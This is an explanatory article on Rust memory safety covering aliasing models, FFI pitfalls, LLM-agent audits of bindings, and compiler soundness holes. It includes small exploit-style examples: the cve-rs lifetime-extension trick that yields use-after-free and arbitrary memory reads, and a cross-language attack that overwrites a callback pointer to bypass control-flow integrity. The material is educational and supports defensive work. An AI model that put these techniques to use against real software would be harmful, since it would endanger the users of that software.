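The author of the next type does use `UnsafeCell`, and obtains the raw pointer correctly through `get`:

```rust
pub struct Log { lines: UnsafeCell<Vec<i32>> }

impl Log {
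    pub fn lines(&self) -> &mut Vec<i32> {
        unsafe { &mut *self.lines.get() }
    }
}
```

The method needs only a shared reference to the log, and any number of those may exist. A caller can therefore call `lines` twice and hold two mutable references to the same vector. The borrow checker doesn't object, because it relies on the method's declared types. Entirely safe code can then do this:

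```rust
let first = &log.lines()[0];
log.lines().push(4);
println!("{first}");
```

If `push` moves the elements, the last line is a use-after-free, even without optimisation. A caller could also get two mutable references to the same element from separate calls and pass them to `write_both`, which might then return 13 or 20.

`lines` would be sound if it required `&mut self`, because the borrow checker would then reject the second call. If callers need to add lines through a shared reference, the type could offer a `push` method that creates the mutable reference internally and finishes with it before returning. Other methods would then have to avoid returning references that remain valid during a call to `push`. A `RefCell` would check for conflicting borrows at run time.

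#### Declaring a type safe to share between threads

The trait `Send`, for types that can safely move to another thread, has a counterpart, `Sync`, for types that several threads can safely use through shared references. A type normally has either trait if all its parts do. As Rust's *Send and Sync* explains, `UnsafeCell` is not `Sync`, so neither `Cell` nor `RefCell` is. `Rc` is neither `Send` nor `Sync`. A programmer can still declare a type `Sync` by hand:

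```rust
struct Shared(Rc<String>);
unsafe impl Sync for Shared {}
```

Two threads can now clone the same `Rc` at once. Each thread reads the count of owners, adds one and writes the result back. If the count is 1, both threads may read 1 and write 2, although the string has three owners. When two of the owners are dropped, the count reaches zero and `Rc` frees the string. The third owner still has a pointer to it, and its next access is a use-after-free.

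Putting the data in a `RefCell` would not make the declaration true. `RefCell` tracks its references with an ordinary count too, so two threads could pass its check at the same time and both receive a mutable reference. The correct types here are `Mutex` and `Arc`. `Arc` is a version of `Rc` that updates its count in a single indivisible step.

A type can also implement only one of `Send` and `Sync`. A thread that locks a `Mutex` receives a guard object, which releases the lock when it goes out of scope. The guard can be `Sync` but is never `Send` because, as Brown University's textbook explains, some operating systems require the thread that took a lock to release it. A programmer who checks only for data races could miss this requirement.

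### Two models of aliasing

Rust cannot simply forbid two mutable references to the same data from existing, because safe code creates them all the time:

```rust
let mut x = 42;
let r1 = &mut x;
let r2 = &mut *r1;
*r2 = 12;
println!("{r1}");
```

The program creates the reference `r2` from `r1` and stops using `r2` before it uses `r1` again, which the compiler accepts. Unsafe code can mix references and raw pointers in much more complicated ways, so Rust needs precise rules for which sequences of accesses it allows.

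The two main proposed models are Stacked Borrows (Jung, Dang and colleagues, 2020) and its intended successor, Tree Borrows. Both are part of the abstract machine and leave the borrow checker unchanged. They give each reference an identity beyond its address, called a tag, and record which pointer the reference came from. Every read or write can change what the program may later do through pointers with other tags.

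Stacked Borrows keeps a stack of tags for each memory location. In the example, the tag of `r2` lies on top of the tag of `r1`. Writing through a pointer removes all tags above its own, while reading through it only disables those that belong to mutable references. A program that later uses a removed or disabled tag has undefined behaviour.

Tree Borrows arranges the tags in a tree, where each new reference is a child of the pointer it came from. A raw pointer shares the tag of its source. Each tag has a permission for each memory location, and other accesses can change that permission. In this table, an "outside" access uses a pointer that is neither the reference nor derived from it.

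| Permission | Allowed through the reference | After an outside read | After an outside write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved (new mutable reference) | Reading; the first write makes it Unique | Reserved | Disabled |
| Unique | Reading and writing | Frozen | Disabled |
| Frozen (new shared reference) | Reading | Frozen | Disabled |
| Disabled | Nothing | Disabled | Disabled |

Both models treat a shared reference to a `Cell` much like a raw pointer, because a `Cell` is meant to be changed through several references. Under Tree Borrows, the shared reference takes the tag of the pointer it came from. A new mutable reference to a `Cell` also stays usable after an outside write, unless it is a function argument. Jung, Kimock and colleagues (2026) point out in *Miri* that, because of this freedom, neither model can replace a separate check for data races.

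#### One program under both models

The following program, adapted from *From Stacks to Trees* (2023), Jung's comparison of the two models, copies the first element of an array into the second:

```rust
let mut a = [7, 0];
unsafe {
    let from = a.as_ptr();
    let to = a.as_mut_ptr().add(1);
    std::ptr::copy_nonoverlapping(from, to, 1);
}
```

Under Stacked Borrows, the program has undefined behaviour:

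1. `as_ptr` takes a shared reference to the whole array, and `from` comes from that reference.
2. `as_mut_ptr` takes a mutable reference to the whole array. The model requires this reference to be unique at once, so it invalidates `from`.
3. The copy reads through `from`, which the model no longer allows.

Tree Borrows accepts the program:

1. The shared reference behind `from` starts as Frozen.
2. The mutable reference behind `to` starts as Reserved. Creating it counts only as a read, so `from` stays valid.
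3. The copy reads the first element through `from` and writes the second through `to`. The write disables `from` for the second element, but the program never uses `from` there.

The result reverses if the program creates `to` first, writes through it, then creates `from` and makes the copy. Under Tree Borrows, the first write makes `to` Unique. Creating `from` counts as a read of the whole array and makes `to` Frozen, so the copy's write through `to` is undefined behaviour. Stacked Borrows accepts this version because it has an exception that keeps raw pointers valid when a read disables the mutable reference they were made from. Jung calls this exception a hack and advises programmers to create all their raw pointers before the first write.

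#### What the optimiser gains and loses

Stacked Borrows doesn't always allow a compiler to swap two adjacent reads, which is a basic optimisation. A program can read through a mutable reference and then through its parent. But if it reads through the parent first, that disables the mutable reference, and reading through it afterwards is undefined behaviour. Under Tree Borrows, reading through the parent first only makes the mutable reference Frozen, so both orders work.

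Tree Borrows rules out some optimisations that insert a write where the original program might not have made one. A new mutable reference isn't unique until its first write, so the compiler can't assume before then that an extra write would be harmless. Jung thinks making common unsafe code legal is worth the loss of these optimisations.

Both models add a stricter rule for function arguments, as this example from Villani and colleagues shows:

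```rust
fn write_and_call(x: &mut i32, opaque: impl Fn()) {
    *x = 13;
    opaque();
    *x = 20;
}
```

The second write replaces the first, so deleting the first is a useful optimisation. But the deletion would change the program's behaviour if `opaque` read the integer through another pointer, printed 13 and ended the program. The models make that read undefined behaviour by protecting `x` until `write_and_call` returns, even if the function never uses `x` again. Rust's compiler already relies on this protection. Jung expects the protection to be the main remaining source of surprises for programmers under Tree Borrows.

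#### How much existing code each model accepts

Villani and colleagues ran the tests of the 30,000 most-downloaded Rust crates in Miri, a tool that executes Rust programs and checks them for undefined behaviour. With Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows both switched off, 460,182 tests passed. Of these, 6,568 broke the rules of Stacked Borrows and 3,023 broke the rules of Tree Borrows, which is 54% fewer. Only 31 tests passed under Stacked Borrows but failed under Tree Borrows.

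Both models therefore accept about 99% of the tests, but most crates contain only safe code, so the difference between the models is more informative. That difference probably understates the advantage of Tree Borrows, because some programmers had spent years using Miri to adapt their code to Stacked Borrows. More tests timed out under Tree Borrows (451) than under Stacked Borrows (63). Villani and colleagues estimate that even if an unusually large share of those tests would have failed, fewer than 100 tests would be newly rejected.

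Twelve of the 31 tests came from `deno_core`, a crate in which one type needed interior mutability but wasn't marked as having it. Stacked Borrows had missed this bug, partly because of its exception for raw pointers. The maintainers of `deno_core` accepted a fix of about 30 lines.

### What Rust has settled

Neither model is official, and Rust's reference manual gives only the main principles. Data behind a shared reference must not change while the reference is live, except inside an `UnsafeCell`. While a mutable reference is live, the program must not access its data through any pointer that isn't derived from it. A reference is never live beyond its lifetime, and a reference passed to a function is normally live for at least the entire call. The first two misuses above break these principles and the third causes a data race, which Rust also forbids, so all three are wrong whichever model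 Rust adopts.

The manual does not specify exactly how long a reference is live, and the models disagree on this point. The 2026 Rust project goal for *BorrowSanitizer*, a new checking tool, describes Tree Borrows as the language's latest aliasing model. But Miri's documentation still lists the checks for both Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows as experimental, with Tree Borrows as the optional one.

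Another open question is whether `Box`, a pointer that owns a single heap value, should restrict aliasing. Rust currently treats it much like a mutable reference, so aliasing its contents can be undefined behaviour. `Vec` also owns heap data but has no such rule for its elements. Jung would like to test whether a light version of the rule could work for both types, while many others think neither should have one.

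The final rules could be looser or stricter than today's. *Towards verifying unsafe Rust programs against Rust's pointer-aliasing restrictions* (2026) expects some relaxation, but Tree Borrows has already become stricter on one point. In 2023, if unsafe code had a shared reference to a pair containing an ordinary integer and a `Cell`, the model allowed the code to change both. Jung preferred this simple approach but expected critics to prevail. By December 2025, Miri's version of Tree Borrows allowed changes only to the `Cell` by default, as Jung reports in *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)*.

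Some code is therefore neither clearly sound nor clearly unsound. In the crate experiment, 3,564 tests passed under Tree Borrows but broke the rules of Stacked Borrows, and Rust has no official rule for which result is correct. Jung says that a program that passes Miri should compile correctly with today's compiler but might have undefined behaviour in future. Programmers can sometimes avoid the uncertainty with a small change. In the array example, swapping the two lines that create `from` and `to` satisfies both models.

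## Calling code written in other languages

Rust programs often use the foreign-function interface (FFI) to call C libraries for encryption, databases or compression. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich, 2024) examined a September 2023 snapshot of crates.io, Rust's main package registry. About 2% of crates declared a foreign function, and about 10% had a version that depended directly on such a crate.

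### What happens at a call

The declaration of a C function and a call to it look like this:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn strlen(s: *const c_char) -> usize;
}

fn length(text: &str) -> usize {
    let s = CString::new(text).unwrap();
    unsafe { strlen(s.as_ptr()) }
}
```

The C function `strlen` counts the bytes in a string up to the zero byte that marks its end. Rust strings don't end with one, so `CString::new` copies the text to a new heap block and adds it. Rust passes the block's address to C as a raw pointer, C returns the count, and Rust frees the block when the `CString` goes out of scope.

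The `"C"` in the declaration selects a calling convention. The convention sets which registers or stack positions hold the arguments, how the result is returned, and whether the caller or the called function cleans up the stack. Rust's own convention may change between compiler versions, so both languages use the convention of the platform's main C compiler. Rust may also reorder the fields of a struct, so a struct that both languages use needs the attribute `#[repr(C)]`, which makes Rust lay out its fields as C would.

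The Rust Project's *External blocks* compares these declarations to "unchecked imports". The compiler never reads the C source. It compiles each call according to the declaration and refers to the function by name. The linker, which joins compiled files into one program, then looks for a function with that name. Function names in compiled C code contain no type information, so the linker can't check the declared types, and a wrong declaration compiles and links without an error.

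The proposal behind `unsafe extern` notes that a wrong declaration could cause undefined behaviour even if the program never called the function.

C's types also don't record which code must free a piece of memory. If a C function returns a pointer to text, the caller may have to free the text, the library may free it at the next call, or it may stay valid until the program exits. Programmers can only find out which applies from the documentation or source code.

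### Typical failures

#### Wrong types

Suppose a C library has a function that fills a buffer with random bytes, and a Rust programmer declares it like this:

```rust
// In C: void fill(uint8_t *buf, size_t len);
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn fill(buf: *mut u8, len: u32);   // should be usize
}
```

On a 32-bit machine, `len` is 32 bits in both Rust and C, so the program works. On a typical 64-bit PC, Rust only has to set the lower half of the register that holds `len`, but C reads all of it. If the upper half isn't zero, `fill` writes far past the end of the buffer. The upper half is usually zero, so tests may pass.

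McCormack and colleagues found six crates with wrong declarations, including one with this mistake in a length parameter. Programmers had written all the wrong declarations by hand. The tool `bindgen` generates declarations from a C library's header files, which makes such mistakes less likely.

#### Pointers that outlive their data

C may keep a pointer after the call returns:

```rust
fn set_name(name: &str) {
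    let s = CString::new(name).unwrap();
    unsafe { lib_set_name(s.as_ptr()) };
}   // Rust frees s here
```

This is fine if `lib_set_name` copies the text. If it stores only the address, the library's next use of the name is a use-after-free. The borrow checker can't detect this because a raw pointer has no lifetime.

Rust can also keep a pointer to memory that C frees. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, give an example from `ssh2`, a crate for connecting to remote machines:

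```rust
let first = session.auth_methods("alice")?;
let second = session.auth_methods("bob")?;
println!("{first}");
```

The method returns a reference to text in a buffer that the C library manages. The second call frees the buffer from the first, so the last line reads freed memory. The program contains no unsafe code, and the compiler accepts it because the method's types don't express that the second call invalidates the first reference.

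#### The wrong allocator

An allocator can only safely free memory that it handed out itself. The following code breaks this rule:

```rust
let p = unsafe { lib_version() };          // C allocates the text
let s = unsafe { CString::from_raw(p) };   // Rust will free it
```

`CString::from_raw` is only for pointers that originally came from a `CString`. When `s` goes out of scope, Rust's allocator frees memory that C's allocator allocated. Mergendahl, Burow and Okhravi point out in *Cross-Language Attacks* (2022) that Rust commonly uses C's allocator by default. The mistake may therefore have no effect until someone builds the program with a different allocator.

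The correct approach is to copy the text and then call the C library's own function to free the original. Some libraries don't offer one, so the only bug of this kind that McCormack and colleagues found had no immediate fix.

#### Invalid values

A Rust enum is a type with a fixed list of possible values:

```rust
#[repr(C)]
enum Status { Ready = 0, Busy = 1 }

unsafe extern "C" {
    fn lib_status() -> Status;
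}
```

If a later version of the C library returns 2, the Rust program has undefined behaviour as soon as it receives the value. It is safer to declare the result as an integer and check it before converting it to `Status`.

Uninitialised memory causes similar problems. In one bug that McCormack and colleagues found, Rust code reserved memory for a struct containing an array and called a C function to fill it in. The function wrote a zero to the array's first element and left the rest uninitialised, because C code would stop reading at the zero. The Rust code then wrongly marked the entire struct as initialised.

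#### Callbacks that panic

A callback is a function that a program gives to a library to call later. Here, a C library calls a Rust function for every column of a table:

```rust
extern "C" fn column_width(n: usize) -> i32 {
    let widths = [10, 20, 30];
    widths[n]
}
```

If the table has a fourth column, the index is 3 and the function panics. With the `"C"` convention, Rust then stops the whole program. With `"C-unwind"`, the panic can continue through the C functions that led to the callback. Those functions end halfway through their work, and C has no automatic clean-up to release their locks or repair their data. Momeu and Sen reported a panic of this kind that passed through the Lua interpreter, and the maintainers of the `mlua` crate fixed it. A callback can avoid the problem by catching the panic and returning an error code.

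The Rust Project's language specification makes it undefined behaviour for a foreign exception, such as one thrown by C++ code, to cross into Rust unless the calling convention's name ends in `-unwind`.

#### C code that breaks Rust's aliasing rules

A C program may write through any pointer to writable data, even one it first received as read-only. Rust's stricter rules still apply to data that Rust code has borrowed. In ten of the bugs that McCormack and colleagues found, Rust code made a pointer from a shared reference and C code wrote through it.

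Five other libraries let C keep a pointer made from a mutable reference. They included the popular compression crates `bzip2` and `flate2`. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

```rust
fn new() -> Compressor {
    let mut stream = Box::new(Stream::default());
    unsafe { c_init(&mut *stream) };    // C keeps this pointer
    Compressor { stream }
}

fn compress(&mut self) {
    self.stream.data = 0;               // disables C's pointer
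    unsafe { c_compress(&mut *self.stream) };
}
```

The stored address stays valid, so a tool that checks only for invalid addresses reports no error. But `compress` writes to the stream without using the pointer that C stored. Under Tree Borrows, this disables the stored pointer, and C's next read through it is undefined behaviour. The fix was to create one raw pointer at the start and use it for every access. `flate2`, which the Rust Project maintains, had more than 130,000 downloads a day at the time.

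Momeu and Sen write that aliasing violations do not corrupt memory with current compilers. The following function, adapted from Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities*, is a counterexample:

```rust
fn check(raw: *mut u8, owned: Box<u8>) {
    assert_eq!(*owned, 0);
    unsafe { *raw = 42 };
    if *owned != 42 {
        unsafe { libc::free(raw.cast()) };
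    }
}
```

Suppose both pointers lead to the same byte. Without optimisation, the byte is 42 when the function compares it, so the function doesn't call `free`. The optimiser may assume that the write through `raw` cannot affect the byte behind `owned`, which was 0 just before the write. It can then remove the comparison and always call `free`. Rust frees the same byte again when `owned` goes out of scope. This example is contrived, so Momeu and Sen may be right about most real libraries, but their statement is too strong as a general rule.

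### Safe bindings

A binding lets Rust programs use a foreign library. It is often split into two crates, one with a name ending in `-sys` that contains the raw declarations, and another that wraps them in types and functions that safe code can use. Like any library, a binding is sound only if safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour through it, whatever the arguments, the order of calls or the thread.

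The binding's author must therefore find every rule of the C library that matters for memory safety, then express it in Rust's types or check it while the program runs. Documenting the rule isn't enough if the function is callable from safe code. Momeu and Sen describe a case in `openssl`, a binding to the encryption library OpenSSL. Its method `init` stored a certificate's address in a C structure and then ran some code supplied by the caller. A comment on another method, `verify_cert`, warned that it worked only during `init`, but safe code could also call it later:

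```rust
context.init(&store, &cert, &chain, |_| Ok(()))?;
drop(cert);
context.verify_cert()?;   // C uses the freed certificate
```

This wrote to freed memory and could crash the program. The maintainers changed the clean-up code at the end of `init` to erase the stored address, so a late call to `verify_cert` now returns an error.

Rules about threads are also easy to miss. The C library libgit2, which reads and changes Git repositories, generally doesn't allow several threads to use one of its objects at once. Its Rust binding, `git2`, declared the type `Diff` to be `Send`, although each diff contains a pointer to its repository. Safe code could therefore move a diff to a second thread while the first thread was still using the repository. A test program showed no visible problem, but ThreadSanitizer, which detects data races, reported them in all ten runs. The maintainers removed `Send`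 from `Diff`, even though this can break existing programs.

### Running Rust and C together

Miri can check Rust's aliasing rules but cannot look for errors inside foreign code. McCormack and colleagues therefore combined it with an interpreter for LLVM, the compiler framework that Rust shares with the C compiler Clang. Their tool, MiriLLI, works as follows:

1. Clang translates the C library into LLVM's intermediate code.
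2. Miri starts to execute a Rust test. When the test calls a C function, MiriLLI converts the arguments and the LLVM interpreter executes the function.
3. The interpreter passes the C code's memory accesses back to Miri, which checks them against Rust's rules. Miri treats C's pointers as raw pointers.
4. If a value's size in the Rust declaration differs from its size in the C code, MiriLLI reports an error.

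The researchers ran 9,130 existing tests from 957 libraries and found 46 bugs in 37 of the libraries. Nine of the bugs were only memory leaks. By December 2024, maintainers had confirmed and fixed 28 of the 46, and nobody had identified any as a security vulnerability.

Only three of the 46 bugs required a change to the C code. The other 43 needed fixes in the Rust code or the declarations, so the main difficulty was using C correctly from Rust.

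The study probably missed many bugs. On average, 61% of the tests stopped at an operation that MiriLLI didn't support, and another 10% ran out of time. However, the researchers didn't check whether the bugs they found affected normally compiled programs.

The study also gives some support to Tree Borrows as a model for code that mixes languages. Ninety tests violated Stacked Borrows in foreign code, but 59 of them showed no violation under Tree Borrows. Some of those 59 stopped early at an unsupported operation. In half of the 90 tests, Rust code passed C code a pointer to part of a block, and the C code moved outside that part. Tree Borrows allows this as long as the pointer stays within the block.

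Yu and colleagues check machine code, which all languages share, so they don't have to interpret each language separately. In their system, CapsLock, each pointer carries information about what it may access. Using one pointer invalidates others that conflict with it, roughly as in Rust's aliasing models. CapsLock found eight previously unknown bugs in crates that Miri couldn't run. It needs a special processor, which so far exists only in emulation.

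### Auditing bindings with language models

A library's tests can miss an unsound function because they normally use the library as intended, and the function may fail only when somebody misuses it. Momeu and Sen asked language models to read the Rust and C code, work out which rules a binding failed to enforce, and write programs that broke those rules.

Momeu and Sen first ran a controlled experiment on `git2` with two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models worked as agents that could read files and run programs on their own. Momeu and Sen tested eight combinations of model and instructions three times each. The 24 audits produced 838 findings and cost $87 in total. A third model, Claude Fable 5.2, classified only one finding as false.

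This error rate is very low, but the judge read the findings without running any programs and came from the same company as one of the models it judged, and no person graded the findings. In a random sample of 50 findings, 17 had no runnable program. Agents reran the programs for the other 33, and 31 fully reproduced the reported result.

The 838 findings also included many repeats, leaving 116 distinct defects, 36 of which were undefined behaviour. The agents could read `git2`'s public list of known bugs and may have copied some defects from it, so Momeu and Sen separately counted the 51 that were not public. Fifteen of these turned up in only one audit, so a single audit is likely to miss many defects.

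Instructions greatly affected the quality of the reports. The share of findings that described one real defect, without repetition or exaggeration, and included the output of a test run was at most 51% for any combination without rules about evidence, and at least 74% with such rules.

Momeu and Sen then audited 16 widely used crates. Most were bindings, including those for OpenSSL, the database SQLite and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, while others wrapped the operating system. The agents found 284 defects. Of these, 36 were incomplete safety contracts and 23 were differences between a binding's behaviour and that of the code beneath it. The other 225 were cases of undefined behaviour:

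| Area | What a sound binding ensures | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted values | Lengths, indices, pointers and data are valid | 66 |
| Lifetimes | No pointer or reference outlives its data | 60 |
| Threads | `Send` and `Sync` match what the library allows | 23 |
| Aliasing | Neither side breaks Rust's aliasing rules | 21 |
| Callbacks | C calls Rust code only when this is safe | 14 |
| Integers | Conversions preserve the number | 12 |
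| Layout | Both sides agree on how types use memory | 9 |
| Ownership | The correct side frees each object once | 8 |
| Unsafe functions | Following the documented contract is enough | 7 |
| Other | | 5 |

Of the 284 findings, 276 came with a program that demonstrated the defect, and safe code alone could trigger 202 of the 225 cases. Excluding one crate with no cost record, the audits cost $1,341 in total at list prices, or under $5 per finding. The median cost per audit was $44.

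Momeu and Sen reported 83 defects. By late November 2026, maintainers had fixed 26 of these and rejected none, and had independently fixed 30 others. Many of the 284 therefore lack a maintainer's confirmation, but a program that demonstrates a bug is strong evidence on its own.

The tests of 957 libraries revealed 46 bugs, while 16 crates contained 225 cases, which suggests that ordinary tests reveal only a small part of the problem. Most of the 225 cases endanger only programs that misuse the library in a particular way.

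The same method found 11 cases of undefined behaviour in the Linux kernel's Rust interfaces to its C code. Momeu and Sen have not shown that an ordinary program could trigger any of them.

### Attacks that cross the language boundary

C code or a faulty binding can break Rust's guarantees, but adding Rust may also weaken defences that the C code already had, such as control-flow integrity (CFI). Before a C program calls a function through a pointer, CFI checks that the pointer leads to a permitted function. This stops an attacker who overwrites the pointer from sending the program to an arbitrary address.

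Papaevripides and Athanasopoulos, in *Exploiting Mixed Binaries* (2020), questioned whether such defences still work when a program also contains Rust or Go. Mergendahl and colleagues credit them with a complete attack on the Firefox browser and describe a wider range of attacks. One uses a struct like this:

```rust
#[repr(C)]
struct Data {
    vals: [i64; 3],
    callback: fn(&mut i64),
}
```

1. Rust passes the address of `vals` to a C function.
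2. The C function has a bug that lets an attacker choose which element it changes. Element 3 is just past the end of the array, where `callback` is stored, so the attacker can replace that address.
3. Rust calls `callback` without checking it, because safe Rust code could not have corrupted it. The program continues at the attacker's address.

If C had made the final call, CFI could have stopped the attack. The C bug can also defeat Rust's own defences, for example by overwriting a vector's stored length so that bounds checks accept indices past the end.

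Mergendahl and colleagues counted opportunities for such attacks in Firefox. Rust accounted for about 27% of the functions but 64% of the calls to addresses held in a register, a kind of call that attackers often target. Rust code also called other languages in 12,118 places. An attacker still needs a memory error in the C or C++ code to exploit these calls, so they are not vulnerabilities in themselves. The researchers used an unoptimised build, which probably contains more calls than the released browser. They didn't measure how many memory errors Firefox avoided by adopting Rust, so their results don't show that Firefox became easier to attack overall.

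In *What is so surprising about cross-language attacks?*, Tušil argues that the second language is incidental to these attacks, since two C functions can also make incompatible assumptions about a pointer, and control-flow integrity (CFI) never prevented the original memory corruption. This is a fair point about the cause, but a company that adds Rust to a CFI-protected C program still needs to know that the Rust code may lack that protection. Tušil accepts that combining components may not preserve their resistance to attack.

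Rust's developers have acknowledged the problem. *2022-10-04 Notes on RFC PR #3296* (2022), written for a discussion of CFI across languages, states that Rust left such calls unchecked. The Rust Exploit Mitigations Project Group's *Rust Exploit Mitigations PG Roadmap for 2025* made removing or reducing all critical cross-language attacks its first goal and called this a requirement for large-scale adoption of Rust.

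The compiler now supports CFI across Rust and C, according to the Rust Project's *Module cfi*, but in late 2025 the compiler's manual still listed CFI as off by default and available only in nightly (experimental) builds. For the Linux kernel, the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Security features status update* (2025) listed CFI for calls through function pointers as available in Rust. Rust still lacked two defences that C compilers offered: clearing used registers when a function returns, and randomising the layout of structs.

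## Soundness bugs in the Rust compiler

The memory errors described so far all need unsafe or foreign code somewhere in the program. But if a compiler bug lets through a program that breaks Rust's rules, that program can corrupt memory even if nobody wrote `unsafe` in it and every library it uses is sound.

### Accepting a bad program or mistranslating a good one

Rust's official compiler, `rustc`, first checks a program and then translates it into machine code. A soundness bug in the type checker makes `rustc` accept a program it should reject. A miscompilation is a wrong translation of a correct program.

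The earlier function `write_both` should always return 13 because its two mutable references must point to different integers. If the compiled function returned 20 for two different integers, that would be a miscompilation. The compiler would have a soundness bug if it let safe code pass two mutable references to the same integer, because the program would then have undefined behaviour even though it was translated correctly.

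Both kinds of bug can corrupt memory. A miscompilation could, for example, delete a bounds check that the program needs. Soundness bugs are harder to fix because the fix makes the compiler reject programs it used to accept, including some that people use every day without trouble. Fixing a miscompilation changes the machine code but leaves every valid program valid.

Soundness bugs are also hard to find automatically. Sim and colleagues cite a survey of 301 `rustc` bugs that classed 22 as soundness bugs, none of which the existing compiler-testing tools had found. These tools run the compiler on many generated programs. A crash is easy to detect, but detecting a soundness bug requires an independent way to tell that a program should not have compiled. Some tools compare several versions of the compiler, which doesn't help if all the versions have the same bug.

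### The hole behind cve-rs

The best-known soundness bug is number 25860 in Rust's issue tracker. A user reported it on 28 May 2015, 13 days after the first stable release of Rust. The program in the report looks like this, with more descriptive names:

```rust
static UNIT: &'static &'static () = &&();

fn relabel<'out, 'data, T>(_: &'out &'data (), v: &'data T) -> &'out T { v }

fn extend<'a, T>(x: &'a T) -> &'static T {
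    let pointer: fn(&'static &'a (), &'a T) -> &'static T = relabel;
    pointer(UNIT, x)
}
```

The function `extend` takes a reference with any lifetime `'a` and returns the same reference with the lifetime `'static`, which lasts for the entire run of the program. The compiler should reject any function that does this.

#### The nested reference

The first line creates a global variable, `UNIT`, which holds a reference to a reference to `()`, Rust's empty value. Both references stay valid for as long as the program runs. The line is harmless, and the program uses `UNIT` only for its type.

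The next function, `relabel`, returns its second argument, `v`. This argument is valid for `'data`, but the return type requires the result to be valid for `'out`. That is correct only if `'data` lasts at least as long as `'out`. The programmer hasn't written this condition, but the type of the first parameter, `&'out &'data ()`, implies it.

In that type, the outer reference points to the inner one. Code that holds the outer reference may follow both at any time during `'out`, so if the inner reference stopped being valid earlier, the code could access freed memory. The type therefore makes sense only if `'data` outlives `'out`, and the compiler adds this as an implied bound. The underscore means that `relabel` ignores its first argument, but the bound still applies, so the compiler rightly accepts the function's body.

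#### The function pointer

`relabel` is safe as long as every caller satisfies the implied bound. If `extend` called `relabel(UNIT, x)` directly, the compiler would check the bound and report an error. `extend` returns a `'static` reference, so `'out` would have to be `'static`, and `'data` can last no longer than `'a`. The bound would then require `'a` to last for the entire program, which the compiler can't assume.

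Instead, `extend` first converts `relabel` to a function pointer, a value that holds a function's address. A function pointer's type lists the parameter and result types but can't include a condition such as "`'data` outlives `'out`", so the compiler has to check all such conditions during the conversion. It checked bounds that the programmer had written out, but not implied ones. Sim and colleagues confirmed this with a later report of the same hole. When they added the bound explicitly, the compiler rejected the conversion.

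#### The call

The last line of `extend` calls the function through the pointer. The pointer's first parameter has type `&'static &'a ()`, but both lifetimes in `UNIT` are `'static`. The compiler accepts `UNIT` because of variance, the rules for when a type with one lifetime may replace the same type with another. A reference that is valid for longer can normally replace one valid for a shorter time, so the compiler may treat the inner reference as valid only for `'a`.

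This is harmless for `UNIT` itself, which really is valid forever. But the compiler has now accepted an argument whose type implies a false condition, and it no longer checks that condition. The call returns `x` at the same address with the lifetime `'static`. A program can use the result like this:

```rust
let r: &'static String;
{
    let s = String::from("secret");
    r = extend(&s);
}
println!("{r}");
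```

Rust frees the string when `s` goes out of scope at the inner closing brace. The borrow checker would normally reject the last line, but `r` is typed as valid forever, so the program compiles and reads freed memory.

#### From a long lifetime to other memory errors

A use-after-free is only the start. The next program uses `extend` to make Rust treat three numbers as a string:

```rust
enum Slot { Text(String), Numbers([usize; 3]) }

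let mut slot = Slot::Text(String::from("hello"));
if let Slot::Text(t) = &slot {
    let text: &'static String = extend(t);
    slot = Slot::Numbers([1, 2, 3]);
    println!("{text}");
}
```

A `Slot` contains either a string or three numbers, and Rust normally uses the same memory for both. A `String` is itself three numbers: the address of its text, its length and its capacity. The program gets a lasting reference to the string, then replaces the string with 1, 2 and 3. The print line will typically treat one of these numbers as an address and crash. An attacker who chose the numbers could make the program read almost any part of its own memory. A version of `extend` for mutable references would let the program write there too.

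The crate cve-rs collects such tricks. According to RustSec's *cve-rs introduces memory vulnerabilities in safe Rust*, it demonstrates buffer overflows, segmentation faults (crashes caused by access to forbidden memory) and other common errors without any unsafe code of its own. The notice describes the crate as a joke that nobody should use. RustSec classes it as "Unsound", not as a vulnerability, and lists no corrected version. A new version of the crate couldn't solve the problem, because the defect is in the compiler. The defect was already known when cve-rs made it famous.

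### Why the repair has taken more than a decade

Rust's developers have partly closed the hole more than once. The first obstacle was a check that rejects the type `&'static &'a ()` when a programmer writes it out, because the outer reference would outlive the inner one. To avoid the check, a programmer only had to replace the type with an underscore and let the compiler work it out:

```rust
let pointer: fn(_, &'a T) -> &'static T = relabel;
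```

Variance makes this possible because a function that accepts a short-lived inner reference also accepts a long-lived one. The compiler can therefore fill in `&'static &'static ()`, which passes the check.

A later change to the compiler, number 129021, closed the hole for function pointers whose lifetimes are all fixed at the moment of conversion. The January 2026 release, Rust 1.93.0, still accepted the program from the duplicate report that Sim and colleagues studied. Even with the change, an additional parameter is enough to reopen the hole:

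```rust
fn relabel<'out, 'data, T>(_: &'out &'data (), v: &'data T, _: &()) -> &'out T { v }

fn extend<'a, T>(x: &'a T) -> &'static T {
    let pointer: fn(_, &'a T, &()) -> &'static T = relabel;
    pointer(UNIT, x, &())
}
```

The new parameter is a reference that `relabel` never uses. Written in full, the pointer's type begins with `for<'c>`, which lets the caller choose a different lifetime `'c` for that reference in each call. Rust's developers call `for<'c>` a binder, and change 129021 does not cover pointers whose types have one.

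The compiler could reject more of these conversions, but the Rust Project says that simple fixes for its open soundness bugs would also break valid code. Its plan, Project Zero, allows some breakage but aims to warn programmers first. The borrow checker cannot yet warn about code that a later version will reject, so the plan begins with a major rebuild of the compiler.

#### The new trait solver

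The first step is to replace the trait solver, the part of the compiler that determines whether a type implements a trait and which implementation to use. For example, a program can copy a value if its type implements the trait `Clone`, and a vector implements `Clone` only if its elements do. To prove that a vector of strings implements `Clone`, the solver first has to prove that a string does. The old solver keeps a list of what it still has to prove and works through it until it is empty.

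*Rust's next-generation trait solver* (Alden, 2026) explains that this method fails when the list leads back to its starting point. Suppose a linked list is printable if its links are printable, and each link is printable if the rest of the list is. The old solver goes back and forth between these two conditions and reports an error. The new one can provisionally assume that the list is printable and confirm this if nothing else remains to prove. As of March 2026, it did so only for a few built-in traits such as `Send`, because a mistake in this logic could make the compiler unsound.

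The work began with Chalk, an experimental solver that Rust's developers started in 2015. They decided against using it in the compiler, partly because its error messages were worse, and began writing the new solver in 2023. Since Rust 1.84, the stable compiler has used the new solver for one task, checking that two implementations of a trait do not overlap.

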